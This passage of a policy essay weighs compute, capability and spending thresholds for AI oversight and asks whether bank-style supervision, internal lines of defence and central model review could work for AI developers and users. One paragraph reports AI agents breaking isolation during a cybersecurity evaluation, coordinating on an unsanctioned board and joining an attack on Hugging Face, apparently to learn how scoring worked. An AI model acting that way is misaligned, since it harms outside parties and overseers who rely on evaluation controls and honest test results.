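Developers can work out before training whether a compute threshold will apply. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a critical paper from the AI developer Cohere, accepts that compute can be measured and that outsiders can verify it. A developer whose training run used three times the limit has much less room to dispute that a law applies than an employer, which can argue that its recruiters give a hiring score little weight.

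Thresholds also keep the number of regulated firms small. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US frontier developers at five to ten in 2025. Close examination takes a lot of staff time, as the European Central Bank found with bank models. A new agency with few technical experts could reasonably hope to know ten companies well, but not every hospital and employer that uses AI.

A more important argument is that some dangers don't show up in any individual use. Suppose 10,000 organizations use the same language model to summarize documents. Each could test its summaries carefully and correctly rate its own use as low risk. None would find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives its developer during testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such properties arise during training and that users can do little to detect or correct them. A government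 that assessed AI only one use at a time could therefore miss the main danger, even if it examined every use.

This argument supports examining the model itself, but it doesn't show that compute is the best way to choose which models to examine. A more modest defense is that regulators should use compute only to choose which models get a closer look. Heim and Koessler take this view in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and the EU's presumption works roughly this way, since the Commission can remove a model from the list or add one.

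### Why compute is an unreliable guide to danger

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months.

A capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when a legislature wrote its law would need only 10^25 a little over two years later. This estimate is uncertain, because the compute needed could plausibly halve every 5 to 14 months, but even at 14 months it would fall tenfold in under four years.

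Cohere makes a similar point by listing small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because a smaller model can use more training compute than a larger one. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is almost twice as much as BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion parameters that trained on only 366 billion tokens. Falcon supports Cohere's point better, because it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and used about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B.

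A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more compute to answer. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates. Using 100,000 tokens on a problem instead of 1,000 takes about 100 times as much compute, but the model's training compute is still 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed how much this could help in mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a later small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects and was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. They also ask whether dozens of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

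California and New York partly address this problem by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning toward the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that reinforcement learning after the initial training had grown from about 1 percent of training compute to 10 or 20 percent. Neither state counts the compute a model uses to answer questions.

*Distillation* is another way to stay under a compute threshold. A developer has a large model write examples and trains a small model on them, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count the compute used to generate such examples, but this may make little difference. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in all. Writing the examples takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and training the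 small model takes 7.2 × 10^23. The total is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, only 15 percent of the European threshold.

Developers can also aim to stay just below the threshold or argue about what counts toward it. A long training run often fails partway and restarts from a saved copy, and a law has to specify whether the lost computation counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states will settle such questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another.

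The wording of SB 53 may leave a larger gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24. The resulting model took 1.01 × 10^26 operations in total, so it is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold, and neither company has done that alone. Read literally, the law would give nobody duties for this model. A court might read it differently, especially if the two companies had planned the arrangement.

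### How many models are above the lines

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. In July 2024, Cohere objected that probably no existing model met the thresholds, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, had probably already passed the European one of 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25. Far fewer were above 10^26, and the first was probably xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

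Those counts are 18 months old and will have risen. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The number of developers should grow more slowly, because one company can release several such models a year. Still, a rule meant for a few exceptional models could eventually cover many ordinary ones and miss efficient models that are more dangerous.

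Lawmakers could let the compute threshold rise as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would add a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But it would release older models from oversight as developers trained bigger ones, even though the older models would be no safer. A developer also could not be sure whether a planned run would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors did first.

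Only the legislature can change the definitions that determine which developers SB 53 covers, but the law requires a yearly review of them. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, considering whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can check. The legislature also acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that California might then need another law.

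### Using capability instead

Compute matters to regulators mainly as a clue to what a model can do, so regulating capability directly seems natural, and existing laws partly do so. The legal test in the EU Act is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. In California and New York, compute and revenue determine which developers need a risk framework, and those developers set their own capability thresholds within it.

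Whether a capability threshold covers the right models depends on how well they are tested. Suppose a law covers any model that can complete at least half of a set of 40 difficult hacking tasks. With good tools and instructions, a model has a 55 percent chance of completing each task, so it should be covered. If the tasks are independent, it will still complete fewer than 20 about 21 percent of the time by chance. If poor instructions lower its chance on each task to 35 percent, it will fall short about 96 percent of the time.

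Adding tasks to the test would reduce the effect of luck but slightly worsen the second problem, because the test would measure the wrong success rate more precisely.

A developer that runs its own tests already gains from a low score. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, the developer may also gain from not testing at all, because it can avoid regulation by not looking for them. Banks at least have to produce a risk estimate. A law that first covered developers and then required them all to test would remove much of the incentive not to test, though developers could still make the tests too easy.

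Capability tests may also come too late, because a dangerous ability may appear while a model is still training, when it is hardest to measure. A government that wants precautions during training, such as protection against theft, therefore needs a trigger that works before training starts. Planned compute can serve as one because a developer can calculate it in advance.

### Covering developers by what they spend

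Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using a company's spending to decide whether it is covered. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they also consider counting only spending on compute.

Once a law covers a company, the regulator can look at everything the company does, which helps because some dangers don't come from any particular model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build a powerful model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately, for example if one is a skilled agent and the other can explain how to make a pathogen.

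Developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also avoids this problem, by letting developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities in their systems, with an extra report before an especially risky decision. Bank supervisors handled a similar question by expecting banks to revalidate a model after a material change, but a bank's credit formula changes much less often than a chatbot.

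A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, including in banking, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. The revenue tests in California and New York already include affiliates' revenue.

One objection to a $1 billion threshold is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheaper models. If a company that spends $50 million could build a model able to help make a biological weapon, the threshold would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for this case, but they argue that the largest developers would still need special oversight.

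Spending is probably a better measure than revenue. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and almost no customers could train a model above 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53, it would have to publish a basic report but would not need a catastrophic-risk framework, because its revenue would be below $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover it as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year. But a spending threshold also becomes outdated as inflation and growing AI budgets bring in more companies, and a regulator may have trouble checking a private company's plans.

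### Two harmful systems that used little compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims. Two government systems, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands, caused a lot of harm, and none of these thresholds would cover them.

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, averaged it over 26 fortnights, and compared that average with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Their yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat them as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and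 would demand repayment unless they could prove otherwise.

The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after learning of their alleged debts.

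Robodebt's arithmetic was simple. Even at 1,000 operations per person, checking a million people would take 10^9 operations, or 10^16 times fewer than the European threshold. The harm, which came through hundreds of thousands of separate letters, also would not count as a catastrophic risk in California or New York. Their laws require a single incident involving a frontier model that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few specified dangers, such as a cyberattack or help with a weapon.

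In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having abused childcare benefits. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges. One cause was an all-or-nothing reading of the law. If a parent received €10,000 toward childcare and had to add €2,000 of their own, but could prove paying only €1,800, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back.

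The authority also used a statistical model to choose which applications its staff should check. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the model, because officials also singled out groups of parents without it, and even a fair model would have sent some families into a system that demanded ruinous repayments for small mistakes. Still, the model affected who faced that system, and a competent reviewer could have questioned its use of nationality without knowing anything about advanced AI.

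The two cases show that a government relying only on compute thresholds would leave out some of the automated systems that have done the most documented harm. They do not show that the thresholds fail at their purpose, since supporters designed them for catastrophes caused by advanced models.

Broader coverage might not have prevented either disaster. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that its use of averaged income was inconsistent with the law. Officials went ahead, and the lawyers, like the people who saw the problem at JPMorgan, could not stop them.

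Even a broad AI law can miss a system as simple as Robodebt. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules and register would probably cover the Dutch model, because they apply to systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. But the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people, as Robodebt's averaging did. The OCC's consequence test for banks avoids this problem because it covers even a simple rules-based agent.

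A definition based on consequences can also cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. Their example is a small business, which the bill exempted as a user, but a larger employer might still have needed the assessment.

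A narrower rule could cover only software whose output directly leads to an action against someone, such as a debt notice or a rejected application. That would include Robodebt and exclude the job advertisement. It might also exclude the Dutch model, because that model only chose which families an official would investigate.

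## Whether the bank approach would work for AI developers and users

By late 2026, a former Federal Reserve bank president, a former bank regulator and several legal scholars had argued for overseeing AI partly the way governments oversee banks. They mostly agree that someone independent should be able to inspect a company's internal workings before anything goes wrong. They disagree about who that should be, and pay much less attention to which AI systems the oversight should cover.

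### The proposals

Wills sets a demanding test for supervision in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the academic article behind the shorter case for it. Governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would achieve the goal, the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could work. The article concludes that supervising developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meets the test.

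Under this plan, supervisors would begin by reading regular reports from developers and spreading good safety practices among companies. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. They would also learn about new abilities that a developer had not yet announced.

A more intensive version would assign a permanent team to each developer. Bank agencies already do this for larger banks, as Tarullo describes, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working on each of the eight largest. The main argument for permanent teams in AI is that a developer may use a powerful new model inside the company, perhaps to help build the next one, well before releasing it, and an examination tied to the release would miss that period.

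Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two Wharton professors, made the case to a wider audience in The Wall Street Journal in May. *Experts Everywhere*, a hostile blog post, quotes their argument that banks are too complex for legislation alone, too important to leave to the market and too changeable for one-time approval. They propose an AI supervisor funded by industry fees. The president could remove its leaders, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily politics. In August, Conti-Brown also recommended stress tests for AI companies, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026).

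Two other proposals start with the AI that banks use. Harker, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025 (American Banker, *Patrick T. Harker*), thinks examiners can make good use of tools they already have. Kelly, in *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, would extend model validation practices to generative AI and agents. For example, a bank could run a second "challenger" agent that questions the first one's decisions and can shut it off, and record how often it does so. Kelly is a model risk consultant who would benefit from more of this work, but is also a former senior regulator who knows what it involves.

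Kelly also suggests that a nonprofit industry body certify vendors' models. Vendors will not show every customer bank their training data and algorithms, but they might show them to a single certifier under a strict confidentiality agreement. Each bank would still have to test how the model works in its own business.

Thomas (2026) gives the most detailed proposal for an industry body in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers, supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the AI proposal, any US developer that maintains a model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more would have to join a similar body. Its staff would audit how members choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Even a model meant only for a developer's own use would have to pass safety tests before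 use. Google published a similar plan in June 2026, and Thomas cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another.

None of these proposals would create a list of every consequential AI system in the economy. Those aimed at developers would apply to only a few companies, much as banking rules are stricter for larger banks. But a large bank's inventory includes its small models as well as its big ones.

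An AI developer's inventory could do the same. Suppose a developer uses a small model to monitor its agents. Training that model may have taken a ten-thousandth of the computation used to train the agents, so no compute threshold would cover it. But if it stops working, the developer may not notice when the agents misbehave. Models that grade safety tests or filter training data could matter just as much. A developer that listed only its largest models would leave out many of the smaller ones meant to keep them safe.

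### Which conditions of bank supervision exist in AI

Bank supervision depends on conditions that took a long time to develop. Some of these conditions exist for AI developers, and a different set exists for organizations that use AI.

| Condition | Banks | Frontier AI developers | Organizations that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A license the government can withdraw | Yes | No federal license in the US | Some, such as hospitals |
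| Confidential access for officials | Broad and continuous | Mostly voluntary | Depends on the industry |
| Capital that must rise with risk | Yes | No | Mainly financial firms |
| Data on outcomes | Daily for trading, slow for loans | Plentiful for common errors, almost none for disasters | Often available if someone collects it |
| Skilled examiners | Some, with fewer after recent cuts | Few, and expensive to hire | Few who know both AI and the industry |
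| A small number of firms | Only among the largest | Yes | No |
| Harm to outsiders | Large, but shareholders lose first | Potentially very large | Often falls on the person the system judges |

Licensing alone is of limited use against modest violations. When Congress created national banks in the 1860s, it let the OCC close a bank that broke the law but gave it few milder powers. Tarullo explains that the OCC often did not use this power, because closing a bank over a modest violation would cut off credit to the people who depended on it. Congress added orders to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and civil fines in 1978, which let supervisors respond to problems while they are still small.

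In 2026 the US government had a similar difficulty with AI. Thomas writes that after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. An agency whose main power is to take a product off the market will probably ignore small faults because the remedy is so drastic. It would be more useful to let supervisors require a developer to fix a weak safeguard within 30 days or limit the number of users until it does.

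Supervisors also need to see what a company keeps private. For example, the first international capital rules required banks to hold capital against promises to lend for more than a year, but not against promises of a year or less. Banks therefore offered many credit lines lasting just under a year. Tarullo notes that the public could not see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and wrote about it. Similarly, a developer could plan its training runs to finish just below a compute threshold, and an outsider would have little chance of finding out why it chose that size.

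Federal access to unreleased models is still voluntary under the June executive order (Hoover Institution, 2026), but bank examinations are mandatory.

*Experts Everywhere* objects that the government is bad at stopping Chinese spies and that officials leak information about companies they dislike. The danger is greater with AI than with banks, because a thief who steals a model's parameters can run the model, while a stolen examiner's report reveals only a bank's weaknesses. Supervisors can reduce this risk by testing models at the developer's offices instead of taking copies, but their notes on how to defeat a model's safeguards would still be valuable to an attacker.

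Supervisors would find it harder to get useful access through the organizations that use AI. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, point out that a bank's traditional credit scorecard was a short, fixed list of factors, which a supervisor could trace through the bank's own documents. Banks now often rent AI models, which keep changing. A hospital that rents one can give a supervisor its contract, its test results and a log of what the model wrote, but it doesn't know how the model works. A government that supervised only users would keep running into this problem.

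Capital rules are the condition that AI most clearly lacks. Bank rules include a decision about how much risk society will accept in return for lending, and Tarullo argues that a supervisor's main job is to stop banks from undermining that decision. If a bank's model understates risk, the supervisor can compare the result with the level of safety that the capital rules were meant to provide. Nobody has made an equivalent decision for AI. California and New York require large developers to follow a risk framework but let them write their own, so a supervisor would have to decide alone how much risk was too much.

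Wills sees the lack of fixed rules as a reason for supervision, because officials can learn about the technology before anyone writes rules that soon go out of date. That is a fair point about the early years, but a developer told to delay a release would reasonably ask what standard it had failed to meet, and two supervisors could give different answers. Even a rough standard would help, such as requiring developers to be able to shut down any agent within five minutes.

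Capital requirements also make some penalties automatic, as when JPMorgan's backtesting results raised its requirement in 2025. Fines are a weak substitute because they can be small relative to a company's revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. An AI rule could instead make how freely a developer's agents can act depend on the developer's record. For example, after three serious incidents in a quarter, a person might have to approve a larger share of the agents' actions until the developer had gone six months without another serious incident.

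Conti-Brown's suggestion of stress tests also faces the problem that AI companies have no equivalent of bank capital. A bank's stress test estimates the capital it would have left after a bad recession. A supervisor could instead measure how well an AI company handles an emergency. Suppose supervisors arrange for one agent at each of three developers to start sending files to an outside server. The first developer stops its agent in 4 minutes, the second in 2 hours and the third in 3 days. The supervisors could use these times to decide which developer to visit first, but not to determine whether any of the three was safe enough.

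The test would be less useful if developers knew in advance what it would involve. In late 2024, after pressure from large banks, the Federal Reserve announced that it would ask for public comment on its stress scenarios before using them. Tarullo notes that this gives banks an early look at the test. An AI developer with the same notice could watch for files leaving the building during the week of the test.

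Users of AI have better data on outcomes than its developers do. A hospital can count the tumors its software missed, at least once patients return with symptoms. A bank can compare an AI-written summary with the original documents. These checks are close to ordinary model validation. A frontier developer can count common errors in the same way, but for disasters it has to rely on tests that find no failures, and it takes an enormous number of trials to rule out rare failures this way. Tarullo describes a similar weakness in banking, where badly made loans may perform well until a recession. A weak safeguard on an AI model can likewise appear to work until a skilled attacker tries to get around it.

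The developers have the advantage in numbers. If a government assigned 20 people to each of ten developers, it would need 200 people. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so the total would be $200 million a year. The industry spends so heavily on computing that it could afford this, and Thomas would raise the money by charging companies that provide computing power. The harder problem is that Congress does not usually let civil servants earn $1 million, which is one of the better arguments for a private industry body.

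No government could assign a team to every employer and clinic that uses AI. Supervisors who already visit these organizations would have to do most of the work, as Harker recommends for banks. They may not have time. The Federal Reserve decided in 2025 to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tarullo cites. Speed is another problem. Hsu wrote for the Systemic Risk Centre that supervisors have traditionally planned their work once a year, by hand, and carried over most of their priorities from the year before. A plan for AI models made in January would be badly out of date by summer.

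Tarullo thinks AI may eventually be the best way to fix the weaknesses of supervision, because it could help with the shortage of expertise and the volume of information. But choosing a supplier would be awkward for supervisors of AI companies, because the most capable tools would come from those companies.

The last condition, harm to outsiders, strengthens the case for oversight but makes the bank method less effective. When JPMorgan's value-at-risk model failed, the bank's shareholders bore the loss, so the bank had a reason to want better models. Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe bank supervision in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* as government and banks managing financial risk together, with the government unable to give up control of the risk that remains. That partnership works best when both sides lose money from the same mistake. An employer whose hiring tool rejects good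 applicants may never notice a loss, and a developer might lose far less from a disaster than the people it harmed. AI supervisors could therefore rely less on a company's self-interest than bank supervisors do, and they would need a way to hear from the people affected.

### Capture, political control and paperwork

Supervisors can start to favor the companies they watch, a problem called regulatory capture, because they may hope to work there later or come to see things the companies' way. *Experts Everywhere* makes this objection by pointing to bank failures in 2023, which it blames on lazy, complacent or incompetent regulators. Tarullo, a more sympathetic critic, concludes that supervision is prone to occasional serious failures even when the officials in charge want it to work, which is in some ways a worse problem.

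The secrecy that lets supervisors see inside a bank also hides their own work. When an examiner reports no problems, the examiner's bosses cannot easily tell whether any were missed, and Congress knows even less. Agencies respond by giving examiners more detailed procedures. Tarullo argues that this can discourage the judgment that makes supervision worthwhile and burden banks with unnecessary demands. If so, secrecy contributes to both capture and paperwork, and adding checklists to prevent capture could increase the paperwork.

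Bank agencies and others have developed partial remedies for capture. They can move supervisors to a different company every five years, make them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and examine the same issue at several companies at once. Comparing companies should work well for AI, because a supervisor who sees how five developers protect their models will notice if a sixth does much less. Rotation and waiting periods would be harder because there are only five to ten developers and few experts. A supervisor barred from working for any of these developers would have to give up a large part of a career.

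Thomas would protect an industry body mainly through its board. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, similar to FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Developers would elect the industry members, and a new independent member would need majority support from both groups. If the body failed to write a good rule by a deadline, the government agency overseeing it could write one instead.

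Thomas also argues that developers will want the body to enforce its rules because they want their rivals scrutinized. This is true of a rule that burdens their rivals more, but every developer gains from a rule that is weak for everyone. The deadline is therefore a more convincing protection than rivalry, if the agency is willing to use it.

That willingness may depend on who is president. The president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so Thomas expects any supervising agency to follow the party in power. Conti-Brown and Werbach accept that the president should be able to remove an AI supervisor's leaders. Bank supervision has become less demanding in 2026, and an AI supervisor could change just as quickly. A private board with long, staggered terms would change more slowly, though it would answer less directly to voters.

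An industry body could build on the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. Lawfare noted in April 2026 that every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to it. But membership is voluntary, and the forum has no legal authority or government oversight.

Some people who know model validation well agree with the criticism that it can become mere paperwork. Kelly describes some validations under the old bank guidance as box-checking that did more to protect banks from examiners than to control risk. AI developers could easily do the same, producing a 300-page safety report for each model that few people read and nobody acts on.

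Supervisors can avoid some of this by repeating a sample of the developer's tests instead of reading about all of them. Suppose a developer reports 200 test results, and 10 are wrong in a way that makes its model look safer. If supervisors repeat 20 tests chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong result is

1 − C(180, 10) / C(200, 10) ≈ 0.66,

where the fraction is the chance that all 10 wrong results are among the 180 tests that nobody repeats. Repeating 40 tests raises the chance to 90 percent. The developer doesn't know which tests the supervisors will choose, so it has a reason to be careful with all of them. This would not reveal a test that the developer should have run and didn't, so the supervisors would also need to think up a few of their own.

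### Who could challenge an AI developer from inside

Although supervisors visit, a bank relies mostly on its own staff to find bad models. Banks often divide this work into *three lines of defense*. The people who build or use a model are the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk managers and validators, who report to different managers, are the second. Internal auditors, who report to the board of directors, are the third and check that the first two are doing their jobs.

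At an AI developer, the first line would be the researchers who train a model and the teams that turn it into products. The second would be a safety team that could delay a release. The second line is the hardest to build because the people who know enough to challenge a frontier model often helped make it. A safety researcher may invent a method for making a model refuse dangerous requests and then have to judge whether the method works, much as if a bank asked the developer of the car-loan formula to validate it.

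Pay also makes independence harder. Suppose a safety reviewer owns $4 million of the company's shares, and blocking a release would lower the share price by 3 percent. The decision would cost the reviewer $120,000. A bank that paid its validators this way would have trouble claiming that they had nothing to lose by finding a fault. A developer could pay its reviewers mostly in cash, though many would then earn less than their colleagues.

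Internal auditors can help without understanding the model in depth. They can check whether a test took place before the release, whether someone shortened it, and whether the product team met the conditions for approval. An auditor who checked only the approval conditions at JPMorgan would have found that the investment office never automated its spreadsheet.

Developers already have some of these arrangements. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Anthropic's policy from the same year gave a "responsible scaling officer" a role in approving the training and release of models, and committed the company to a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures. The major developers have since agreed to hire outside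 safety auditors by the end of December 2026.

These arrangements give some people the job of objecting, but it is harder to tell whether they can stop anything, because a developer's leaders can overrule an adviser. The most useful evidence would be a record of the releases that a developer delayed or changed because of an internal objection, with enough detail for a supervisor to check it. A supervisor should visit any developer that has released 30 models without ever recording such a case.

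To strengthen the second line, Thomas proposes that each developer appoint safety officers, who would sit on a cross-company committee and could take concerns directly to the industry body's board. Officers who sign off on important tests might need a license from the body. An officer who approved a bad test could then lose the right to do the same job elsewhere, while one who resigned in protest would keep a credential that other developers recognized. Developers would still pay the officers' salaries but would no longer be the only ones judging their work.

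Outside auditors have more distance from the company they audit, but that company usually chooses and pays them. An audit firm with five AI developers as clients might lose a fifth of its income if one left. A supervisor could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to developers and paying them from an industry fee. The supervisor would also have to make sure that auditors saw more than the developer chose to show them.

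Outside reviewers can have the skill to examine AI agents' behavior and reasoning, as METR, an independent evaluator, showed after an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. But METR investigated after the break-in, while effective challenge in a bank is meant to come before anyone relies on the model.

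AI could also provide some of the challenge, as in Kelly's proposal for a second agent that can overrule the first. This is cheap and works around the clock. But if both agents run on the same model, the second may approve an error for the same reason the first made it. A developer would need to plant known errors and measure how many the second agent caught.

### What it would cost to cover every system

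Critics often object that broad oversight would cost too much, but the cost depends heavily on what "covering" a system means. Suppose the AI developers, hospitals, employers and public agencies in one region together have 1,000 AI systems. Forty could seriously harm someone if they failed, and three of those are above a compute threshold. Listing a system takes 2 hours, and reviewing it independently takes 400.

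| Approach | Calculation | Hours | Full-time staff for one year | Consequential systems reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every system | 1,000 × 400 | 400,000 | 222 | 40 |
| List every system and review the consequential ones | 1,000 × 2 + 40 × 400 | 18,000 | 10 | 40 |
| Review only systems above the threshold | 3 × 400 | 1,200 | 0.7 | 3 |

The staff numbers assume that each person works 1,800 hours a year. Reviewing every system takes 22 times as much staff time as listing them all and reviewing 40, and nearly all the extra time goes to systems that could do little harm. Critics who say that society lacks the resources to examine every AI system are right if that means reviewing them all, but bank supervisors did not ask for this with banks' models.

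Listing everything and reviewing 40 systems still takes 15 times as many hours as reviewing only the three largest. The list takes just 2,000 of the 16,800 extra hours, and the other 14,800 go to reviewing 37 more systems. Whether those reviews are worth doing depends on how much harm they prevent.

Suppose each review has a 5 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. Reviewing the three largest systems finds 0.15 flaws on average, or one for every 8,000 hours of work. Reviewing all 40 finds two, or one for every 9,000 hours including the time for the list. The broad approach is almost as efficient at finding flaws. But a flaw in one of the largest models might do much more damage, so a government that had only 1,200 hours should probably spend them on those models.

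These figures assume that someone has correctly identified the 40 consequential systems, but owners have an incentive to rate their systems too low. Suppose they rate 10 of the 40 as minor, which puts them among 970 low-rated systems. If an auditor picks 50 of the 970 at random, the sample has a 41 percent chance of including at least one of the 10. At 8 hours each, the checks would take 400 hours, as long as one full review. An auditor who looked first at systems that handle medical records or job applications would probably do better.

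The organizations would do most of this work themselves, as banks do, so the government would not need to employ all ten people. But small organizations could struggle with the cost. At $150 an hour, a 400-hour review costs $60,000. A large hospital could pay that for a tool that helps diagnose thousands of patients, but a small clinic might give up the tool or keep using it without listing it.

### When many systems use the same model

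The example so far treats the 40 consequential systems as separate, but many AI tools are built on a few general-purpose models. Suppose 30 of the 37 smaller systems use the same language model, which is one of the three systems above the threshold. For each of those 30, reviewers spend 250 hours testing the language model and 150 on the particular use, such as summarizing patients' records. In total, they spend 7,500 hours asking similar questions about the same model, and none of them can see how its developer trained it.

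A central reviewer with access to the developer could test the shared model once, for 2,000 hours instead of 400. Each of the 30 users would then need to spend only the 150 hours on its own use.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| List 1,000 systems | 2,000 |
| Review the shared model in depth | 2,000 |
| Review the other two large models | 800 |
| Check 30 uses of the shared model | 4,500 |
| Review the remaining 7 systems | 2,800 |
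| Total | 12,100 |

The total falls by about a third, from 18,000 hours to 12,100, and the shared model gets a much better review than any user could give it. This is the main attraction of Kelly's proposal for central certification. A compute threshold also looks more useful, because reviewing the three largest models now covers part of the risk in 30 other systems.

Central review covers only part of the risk, however. A central reviewer might find that the model rarely invents facts and refuses to help make weapons, but would not learn that one hospital's version leaves allergies out of its summaries because of how the hospital wrote its instructions. Someone at the hospital has to check for that, and a government that reviewed only the model would not know the hospital was using it.

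Shared models also change the pattern of failures. Suppose each of the 30 systems has a 2 percent chance of failing seriously in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of 0.6 systems will fail each year, and about 55 percent of years will have no failures. If every failure comes from a flaw in the shared model, the average is still 0.6, but nothing fails in 98 percent of years and all 30 systems fail in the other 2 percent. A long period without failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the systems share a model. If all 30 fail at once, the hospitals may have no working alternative.

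A complete list helps here even if nobody uses it to plan reviews. If one hospital discovers a dangerous fault in the language model, a regulator whose list names the model behind each system can warn the other 29 users that day. Without the list, the regulator would have to ask the developer, which may know its customers' names but not what they use the model for.

Central review also has a drawback, because it replaces many separate attempts to find a flaw with one. Suppose 30 users each review a model, and each review has a 10 percent chance of catching a particular flaw. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. A central reviewer with better access might have a 60 percent chance. In practice the users' reviews would overlap a good deal, and a hospital that found the flaw might tell nobody. But users would still notice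 things that the central reviewer had not thought to test, so a certifier should collect fault reports from them and review the model again when several describe the same problem.
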